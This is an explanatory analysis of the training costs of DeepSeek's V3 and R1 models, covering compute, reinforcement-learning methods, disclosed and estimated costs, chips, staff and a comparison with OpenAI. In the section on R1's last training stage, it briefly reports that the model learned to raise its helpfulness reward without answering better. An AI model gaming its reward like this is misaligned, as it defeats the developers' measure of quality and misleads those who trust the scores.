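Dense models of the same period are a natural comparison for V3. They include Meta's Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model description, gives the GPU-hours for the Llama models. The FLOP figures below are based on the rule of six FLOPs per active parameter per token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training FLOP | GPU-hours |
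|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million |

DeepSeek tested the base versions of three of these models under the same conditions. Comparing base models is fairest here because it leaves out differences in post-training.

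| Test | V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 64.4 | 58.3 | 52.8 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual knowledge) | 82.9 | 71.9 | 82.7 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| Text prediction error (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |

V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's tests, with less than a tenth of the arithmetic. V3's techniques explain only part of this gain in efficiency, because Qwen, a dense model like Llama, also beat Llama on MMLU-Pro and MATH with about a fifth of the arithmetic. Qwen's advantage must come from something other than a mixture of experts, most likely better training data for such tasks.

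DeepSeek had probably improved its data as well. For V3 it increased the share of mathematics and programming, removed more repetitive text and added more languages. As one would expect from this change, V3 is well ahead of Llama in mathematics and programming. Its leads are even larger on some tests of Chinese knowledge, probably also because of the data, since most of V3's training text was in English and Chinese. It is impossible to tell how much the data contributed, because DeepSeek published neither the data nor the exact proportions. Data can matter a great deal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and more training, since Meta hardly changed the architecture.

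The benefit of the mixture of experts is clearer in factual knowledge and general text prediction. On both, Qwen was far behind Llama, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, while V3 roughly matched Llama and took a small fraction of the computing to train. A likely reason is that V3 can store facts in all 671 billion parameters even though it uses only 37 billion at a time. Differences in training data could also explain some of these results.

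Llama 3.1 70B is also an imperfect comparison. Training it took twice as much arithmetic as training V3, yet the finished version scored 66.4 against V3's 75.9 on MMLU-Pro and 46.7 against 59.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. But Meta deliberately trained it for longer than was efficient, to get a better model that would still be cheap to run. A larger model trained on less text would have made better use of the same computing.

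V3 also benefited from post-training that included answers from an early R1-type model. When DeepSeek tried this on the last version of V2, the model's score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2. That improvement came from another model's reasoning, not from the efficiency of V3's pre-training.

V3 used about 2.4 times less arithmetic than Qwen and did better on every test in the table. If the two companies' data were about equally good, this suggests that V3's design reduced the arithmetic needed by at least a factor of two or so compared with a good dense model of late 2024. The saving could be several times larger for factual knowledge. To measure the saving properly, DeepSeek would have had to train a dense model on V3's data with the same amount of computing, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes no such experiment.

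## What turning V3 into R1 required and cost

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from V3-Base, the base model of V3. The first, R1-Zero, was an experiment that used reinforcement learning alone. The second, R1, was the product, and its training built on R1-Zero's outputs and added stages to make the answers readable and generally useful. Most of the computing went into R1-Zero.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave V3-Base a bare instruction to write out its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It showed the model no worked solutions. Solutions written by people often leave out the checking and backtracking that led to them, and DeepSeek suspected that imitating them would hold the model back. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, each training step then went as follows:

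1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 answers in all.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it runs the code on test cases. There is also a reward for using the markers correctly.
3. The program converts each score r into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer is than the other answers to the same question: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 scores) / standard deviation of the 16 scores.
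4. Training adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 use the markers properly. The mean score for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a right answer counts for more on a question the model rarely gets right. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores do not differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

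DeepSeek had introduced the method, called group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a much smaller model. The method also limits how much a single update can gain by making a good answer more likely, and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the copy every 400 steps.

The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict the final score from a partly written answer. The second model is normally about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. Predicting the score is especially hard when the reasoning is long, because the first model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. Using the group's average score as the baseline makes the second model unnecessary. In DeepSeek's test on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older method did much worse with its default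 settings but came close after careful tuning. The new method's main advantage was therefore that it needed less memory and computing and was easier to use.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training but common after step 8,000. Training made long answers and self-correction more likely because answers with these traits were right more often, although DeepSeek did not reward either trait directly.

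### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and did not follow general instructions well. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

The first stage, called a "cold start", was fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To make these examples, DeepSeek had R1-Zero produce several solutions to each problem and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

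DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a small model, this reward slightly lowered programming performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. This produced a larger set of about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, partly reused from V3's post-training, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set.

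The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps. It combined the automatic checks with two reward models, which are trained to score answers, one for helpfulness and the other for safety. DeepSeek used general instructions and these preference scores only in the last 400 steps. When training with the scores ran longer, the model tended to learn ways to raise its helpfulness score without giving better answers. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

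DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following format instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, judged by another model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
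| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero in competition mathematics. It improved more in programming, and most in following instructions and answering ordinary requests.

### The $294,000

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025. It first did so that September, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in the journal Nature. The supplement puts the cost at $294,000, again assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

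| Item | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some press reports got this wrong. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, gave the full sum but mentioned only the 80 hours, leaving out R1-Zero, which accounts for more than two thirds of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, 80 hours on 512 chips cost $82,000, and reaching $294,000 would take a rate of about $7.18. A figure of 648 chips also circulated, apparently from a misreading of the supplement's "64*8", which means 64 servers with eight chips each.

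The $294,000 excludes the training of V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, so treating it as the price of the whole model is a more serious mistake. The same Reuters story set the figure beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the sum came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subheading said DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000. Training V3-Base and R1 cost about $5.9 million in chip time, of which the reasoning training was 5%. Like V3's figure, this total leaves out the experiments.

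### Why the outside estimate was too high

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training that turned V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million, about 3.4 times the amount DeepSeek later disclosed. Epoch AI had calculated that figure for R1-Zero alone and did not double it for R1's second round because it was unsure of its assumptions. The estimate is therefore better compared with R1-Zero's cost of $202,000, and it is about five times that amount.

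| | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of answers was too high by a factor of about 100. DeepSeek had not published the number in January, so Epoch AI borrowed settings from *DeepSeekMath*, which lists 64 outputs per question and a "training batch size" of 1,024. Epoch AI read the 1,024 as questions. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek uses the same term for the number of answers (32 questions times 16 answers make a batch of 512), so the earlier model probably trained on only 16 questions per step. Epoch AI had named these two settings as the biggest source of uncertainty, but it had expected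 an error of about a factor of two.

Epoch AI also assumed that the chips would work about as efficiently as in pre-training, an error that partly cancelled the first. R1-Zero needed only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 4,000 tokens per answer and its count of the arithmetic per token. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 17 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip, a twentieth of the rate in V3's pre-training. If the answers were twice as long on average, the rate would still be only about an eighth of the pre-training rate. Epoch AI had considered even a fivefold drop in efficiency unrealistic.

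Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model has to write its answers one token at a time. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and then used them for 16 training steps. The 198 hours cover 650 such rounds of about 18 minutes each. A single answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI gave for DeepSeek's public service, and most other answers finish long before that. The chips also spend time checking answers and loading different models into memory. DeepSeek's reported hours are therefore plausible, and a better-organized lab could do the same training in much less time.

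### Why this step was cheap

V3-Base could learn from its own attempts mainly because it could already solve some of the problems. Its starting average on the AIME was 15.6%. A model that answers a question correctly at that rate has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is only 15%, and the model would learn nothing from most questions.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor, though. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the AIME after about 10,000 steps of the same kind of training,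 compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a base model already has. *DeepSeekMath* reported that it made the model's most common answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. DeepSeek concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The model had 7 billion parameters and a short training run, so the conclusion may not fully apply to R1-Zero.

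Automatic checking was the second reason. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answer, with training a chatbot to suit people's subjective tastes. DeepSeek could score 5.3 million answers without paying anyone to read them. Preparing the questions still took work, because programming contest sites keep their test cases private. For more than 7,000 problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate tests, then filtered the tests using solutions known to be right or wrong.

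The need for automatic checking also limited what R1's reinforcement learning could improve. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. It did little reinforcement learning on practical software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 was only moderately better than V3 in that area, scoring 49.2% against 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix.

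Finally, the method was new: OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model only four months before R1 came out and had not published how it worked. No developer was yet known to have spent a large sum on this kind of training, so a small run could bring a developer close to the best released models. R1-Zero was probably far from the method's limit, since its performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. The low cost of such an early run is weak evidence about the cost of staying competitive once rivals had scaled up the same training.

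### Smaller models and cheaper copies

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on its 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
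| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o in competition mathematics by a wide margin, but it was far behind in science, where factual knowledge matters more.

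DeepSeek did not say what the distillation cost, but the data allow a rough estimate. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek made two to three training passes over them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that training takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that is between 1,300 and 2,000 GPU-hours, or about $3,000 to $4,000.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 on the AIME, while the distilled one scored 72.6. Copying R1's reasoning was therefore cheaper and more effective for a model of this size, but it was possible only because R1 already existed.

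University researchers produced reasoning models for even less. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, about 7 GPU-hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's assumed price. The researchers also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%. On competition mathematics, the model beat o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, by up to 27%.

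Two projects at the University of California, Berkeley, also reported very low costs. Sky-T1, which came out shortly before R1, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on about 17,000 examples for under $450 and roughly matched o1-preview in mathematics. TinyZero applied R1-Zero's method to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for less than $30. The model learned to check and revise its attempts at Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Sky-T1 and s1 used no reinforcement learning, so TinyZero is the closest of the three to a replication of R1-Zero, but it covers only one narrow task.

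The reasoning examples also came from other developers' models. Sky-T1 used examples from an Alibaba reasoning model. The first version of s1 was trained on examples from Google's Gemini, and according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), its successor s1.1 used examples from R1. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success of s1 as a sign that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained model, since a thousand examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics.

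The base model was by far the largest cost behind s1, and Alibaba had paid for it. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 72-billion version, pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's. That much computation would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours at the speed of DeepSeek's chips, roughly 400,000 times as many as the s1 team needed for fine-tuning.

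## What the figure left out: experiments, chips and staff

V3 and R1, like the cheap copies of R1, relied on earlier spending, most of it by DeepSeek and High-Flyer. A three-level ledger makes this spending easier to follow.

| Level | What it covers | Rough amount | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | Chip time for V3 and R1 | $5.9 million | Well: DeepSeek reported the hours, and outside checks support those for V3 |
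| Development program | The final runs, the experiments and a year of salaries | $30–100 million | Poorly: the estimate rests on other labs' budgets and on reported pay |
| Capital | Chips, servers and networks | At least $200 million, perhaps $1.6 billion | The lower amount fairly well, the higher one poorly |

Adding these amounts together would count the same chips twice, because the $2 rent already covers part of their purchase price.

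### What the experiments cost

DeepSeek never said how much computing its experiments took, but it described some of them in enough detail to estimate their cost. The largest was the test of 8-bit training on a model of about 230 billion parameters, roughly the size of V2. A model of that design uses about 21 billion parameters per token, so training it on 0.9 trillion tokens takes 6 × 20.9 billion × 0.9 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 3.4% of V3's pre-training. At the speed and price of V3's own run, that would take about 92,000 GPU-hours and cost $183,000. The test needed two such runs, one in 8-bit and one in 16-bit arithmetic, and the 16-bit run was probably slower.

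The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has similar comparisons for the load-balancing bias and for predicting two tokens at once, each at two model sizes. If DeepSeek trained every one of these models separately, they would have cost about 19% as much as V3's pre-training, or $1 million. The one outright failure in the report, a 16-billion-parameter model that diverged, had trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $7,000.

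DeepSeek surely ran many more experiments than it published. According to Interconnects, labs normally try out ideas in thousands of runs on small models, with perhaps 1 to 7 billion parameters, before they risk a large one. It guesses that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the reported computing, which would have cost $11 million to $22 million. The total depends heavily on the size of the small models. A thousand runs with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens each would take 1.8 times as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training, while a thousand with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each would take only 4% as much.

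Part of the cost of V2 also belongs to V3's development, because V3 reused V2's main design. DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31% of the compute used to pre-train V3. That would cost $1.7 million at V3's training speed, but V2 probably trained more slowly, because DeepSeek didn't introduce its 8-bit method until V3. Patel and colleagues reported that a team spent several months developing V2's compressed attention.

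Other work is harder to price. DeepSeek has not disclosed the cost of the early reasoning model, identified by Interconnects as R1-Lite, that supplied training data for V3. DeepSeek also trained separate models for fields such as mathematics and programming, only to write example answers for V3's fine-tuning. For R1, it first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the promising results gave the company the confidence to move to the full-size model. Nobody outside the company knows how much other work it tried and abandoned.

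Another way to estimate the total is from labs that have disclosed their budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, did so when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of each company's R&D computing spending that went to the final runs of its released models. They had an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column below applies each company's share to the $5.9 million for V3 and R1.

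| Company | R&D computing in about a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied total for V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $26 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $48 million |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $61 million |

Three companies are few to base an estimate on, and their shares are uncertain. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its video models, but Denain and Wu say that figure is too low because they could remove the video models only from the final runs, not from the total. The shares also cover everything a company worked on in a year, including projects unrelated to its main language model.

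DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster offers a rough check on the cost of the whole program's computing. The company could legally buy H800s only until October 2023, so it probably had these chips for all of 2024. A year of use provides about 18 million GPU-hours, worth $36 million at $2 each. V3's training run took 57 days, which left most of the year for experiments. A total of $20 million to $60 million therefore seems reasonable. This is several times the published figure, but far below the hundreds of millions that some people took to be V3's real cost.

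### The chips High-Flyer had already bought

High-Flyer built its first AI cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, in 2020 for about 200 million yuan ($30 million). In 2021 the company replaced it with Fire-Flyer 2, which had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, and reportedly cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). The replacement came before the United States restricted exports of such chips and two years before DeepSeek was founded.

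The engineers built the second cluster for about half the cost of the standard version, as An, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. Instead of Nvidia's complete DGX servers, they used A100s on ordinary plug-in cards, which were 17% slower at the multiplications used in training but made each server 40% cheaper. They also designed a simpler network with 122 switches, where a DGX cluster of this size would have needed 1,320. The cluster drew a little over 3 megawatts.

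Cheaper hardware required better software. Several dozen in-house developers wrote programs to exchange data between the chips, supply the training data, schedule jobs and recover from failures. Nearly everyone credited on the Fire-Flyer paper is also credited on the V3 paper. By the time DeepSeek had to get good performance from the H800 despite its slow connections, its engineers had spent years on a similar problem.

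In August 2024, An and colleagues, writing for DeepSeek, described its cluster of 10,000 A100s and said the company used it to train its language models. CTV News mistakenly reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had just acknowledged owning A100s for the first time, in the supplement to the R1 paper.

The old cluster still had substantial computing power. In a test of pure multiplication, each A100 reached 220 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips ran at just a third of that speed in real training, the 10,000 A100s would do about as much useful arithmetic per day as the 2,048 H800s did during V3's run. The A100s had less memory and much slower network connections than the H800s, so they would have been poorly suited to training V3 itself. But they could run many small experiments while the H800s were busy.

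The H800s were also expensive to buy. At $30,000 each, the price Interconnects used for H100s, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, excluding the network and the rest of the servers. An owner renting them out at $2 an hour each would need about 20 months of uninterrupted use to earn that back. An and colleagues estimate that renting from a cloud provider for about two years can cost as much as buying a whole cluster. For $5.6 million, a newcomer could rent V3's cluster for eight weeks, if a provider offered those terms, or buy fewer than 190 of the chips.

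DeepSeek's way of working needed more than 2,048 chips. Four months before V3 came out, An and colleagues wrote that researchers often need to train several models at once, and that AI developers therefore need clusters of at least tens of thousands of GPUs.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The most widely cited estimate comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. They put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a later model for the Chinese market. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives their breakdown, including the A100s:

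| Chip | Estimated number | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Bought in 2021, before the export restrictions |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal to sell to China until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Grey market, despite the American export ban |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal to sell to China at the time |

heise online also suggests a plausible origin for Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He may have heard the total for all Hopper chips and taken them for H100s. The difference matters because Nvidia greatly reduced the H20's computing power to comply with the export rules. The H20 has plenty of fast memory, which makes it useful for running finished models, but 30,000 of them add much less to a lab's training capacity than 30,000 H100s would.

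SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips. It put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion (some press reports gave $1.3 billion) and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The first figure follows from the chip counts, since 20,000 H100s and H800s at $30,000 per chip would cost $600 million. The estimates therefore depend on whether the chip counts are right.

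There are several reasons to be cautious about SemiAnalysis's chip estimate. The firm kept its detailed model for paying customers and did not publicly explain how it counted the chips. It mentioned that DeepSeek had ordered H20s but not how many had arrived. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading, and needed some to serve its own customers, so only part of them were available for developing models.

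The operating cost is particularly hard to interpret, because the public part of the analysis does not give the period the cost covers. Interconnects estimates that electricity for a cluster of 10,000 or more such chips costs over $10 million a year. At about that rate, electricity for 60,000 chips would cost $60 million a year. The $944 million must therefore consist mostly of other expenses or cover several years of operation.

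Later data also weakened one of SemiAnalysis' arguments that DeepSeek had a large stock of chips. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that the R1 paper omitted the amount of computing because the figure would show that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its story suggested. DeepSeek published the figure that September, and it was small, at 147,000 GPU-hours. The omission was therefore not evidence for the estimate of 50,000 chips, although the small figure does not disprove that estimate.

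Interconnects cited lower estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalents". The low end came from the newsletter ChinaTalk and the high end from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. An H100 does roughly three times as much arithmetic as an A100, so 50,000 A100 equivalents would be about 17,000 H100s. Either Patel's estimate grew a great deal within a month or someone mixed up the units.

The H100s are the most disputed part, since DeepSeek could not have imported them legally. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a Reuters story from June 2025, quoted an unnamed American official as saying that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them. The official said the company had also sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though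 far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify a number, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

Nvidia replied that its own review found DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Both accounts could be true, since DeepSeek may have trained V3 and R1 on H800s, as it says, and kept some H100s for other work. Neither side was neutral. The official was defending the American restrictions, and Nvidia had an interest in showing that its chips reached China legally. Reuters also noted that Chinese companies could still legally use restricted chips remotely, in data centres outside China. The official said DeepSeek was seeking such access. If DeepSeek got it, counting only the chips it owned would understate its computing power.

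The well-documented part of DeepSeek's capital is its 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s, which together cost about $210 million. DeepSeek probably had more H800s, because a company that trained its main model on 2,048 chips for two months would have needed others to serve customers and continue its research. The true total could be anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to the $1.6 billion estimated by SemiAnalysis.

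Some later accounts confused this capital with the cost of V3. In April 2025, Zegart and Johnston wrote in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that experts put V3's true computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. That figure matches estimates of the company's spending on chips over its whole history, or of its total spending in a year. DeepSeek still had the chips after training V3 and could use them to train its next model.

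### The staff

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and growing quickly, but its papers list more authors than that. Zegart and Johnston counted 197 for V3: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two who belonged to two groups. The research and engineering group alone is larger than the "hundred Chinese programmers" of the QQ.com headline. R1 had 194 authors, 18 of them marked as core contributors.

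The author lists are probably longer than DeepSeek's payroll because they include people who had left, ten of them in V3's case, and some who worked mainly for High-Flyer. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared employees as well as chips. The number of contributors is a better measure of what V3 required than the payroll, although some may have contributed very little.

Pay is even less certain. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek "allegedly" offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. High-Flyer had earlier advertised salaries of up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for AI scientists. If all 150 employees earned that much, the annual bill would be $42 million, a generous upper limit since most surely earned less. Interconnects estimated that staff could easily cost over $10 million a year. Even $10 million is almost twice the cost of V3's final run.

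Zegart and Johnston also found past employers and universities for 201 of the 223 people who had written DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these, 111, or 55%, had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, most of them for just a year. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update found almost the same share with only Chinese affiliations, 53.5%, in a larger group of authors.

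These results come from OpenAlex, a database that sometimes seems to have confused researchers who share a name. The study lists Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among the people who moved between China and the United States several times, which does not fit his known career. It also lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at a children's hospital in Boston and at the drug company Otsuka. Such mistakes give people foreign employers they never had, so the true share of researchers trained entirely in China is probably higher than 55%.

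The same problem weakens the study's argument that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people who wrote OpenAI's o1 system card, the safety report for that model. On the h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, DeepSeek's median was slightly higher, at 7 to OpenAI's 6. The 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers had a median of 501 citations, but their experience of building one model after another together may have mattered more than their academic records.

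DeepSeek's chips also helped it hire. CTV News reported that DeepSeek was one of the few Chinese companies with an A100 cluster, which attracted some of the country's best researchers. According to Patel and colleagues, its job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. A lab that had only rented a cluster for eight weeks could not have offered this.

### The same ledger for OpenAI

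OpenAI is the natural company to compare with DeepSeek, because V3 and R1 were widely measured against its GPT-4o and o1. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its computing budget in 2024:

| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion |
| Running models for customers | $1.8 billion |
| Total | about $6.8 billion |

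The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately, with wide margins of error. For GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in early 2025, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or about 30 to 140 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for V3.

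GPT-4o is a fairer comparison, since DeepSeek aimed to match it with V3. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 to 15 times as much as V3's pre-training. That would cost $16 million to $81 million at $2 per GPU-hour and the useful speed per chip that Meta and DeepSeek both reached. V3's final run was cheap by comparison, but it came seven months after GPT-4o, and training methods had improved in the meantime.

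The best way to compare whole programs is by a full year of research computing. DeepSeek's year was worth $36 million if it used only its 2,048-chip cluster. It was worth about $350 million if DeepSeek had all 20,000 of the H800s and H100s in SemiAnalysis' estimate and kept them busy with research all year. OpenAI's $5 billion is 14 to 140 times as much. OpenAI was also working on more things, including the video generator Sora, but this can hardly explain most of the difference. MiniMax's $141 million and Z.ai's $216 million fall within DeepSeek's range.

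Capital is harder to compare because OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024 and rented its computing from cloud companies. One solution is to turn DeepSeek's capital into a yearly cost. If SemiAnalysis's estimates of $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operations cover four years, they come to about $640 million a year, a little under a tenth of OpenAI's $6.8 billion. DeepSeek's real cost was probably lower, since the estimates include chips that High-Flyer used and H20s that may not have arrived.

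| Measure | DeepSeek | OpenAI | OpenAI as a multiple of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for the final run (V3 and GPT-4o) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 to 15 |
| Research computing in 2024 | $36–350 million | $5 billion | 14 to 140 |
| All computing, per year | up to $640 million | $6.8 billion | 11 or more |
| Authors (R1 paper and o1 system card) | 194 | 265 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek was therefore lean in both chips and money. The evidence on staff is weaker, because DeepSeek and OpenAI may have credited people by different rules, and a system card and a research paper are different kinds of document. Still, the numbers don't suggest that a handful of people at DeepSeek did the work of hundreds at OpenAI.

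The gap in spending has since widened. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research computing to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, and later reported that the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026.

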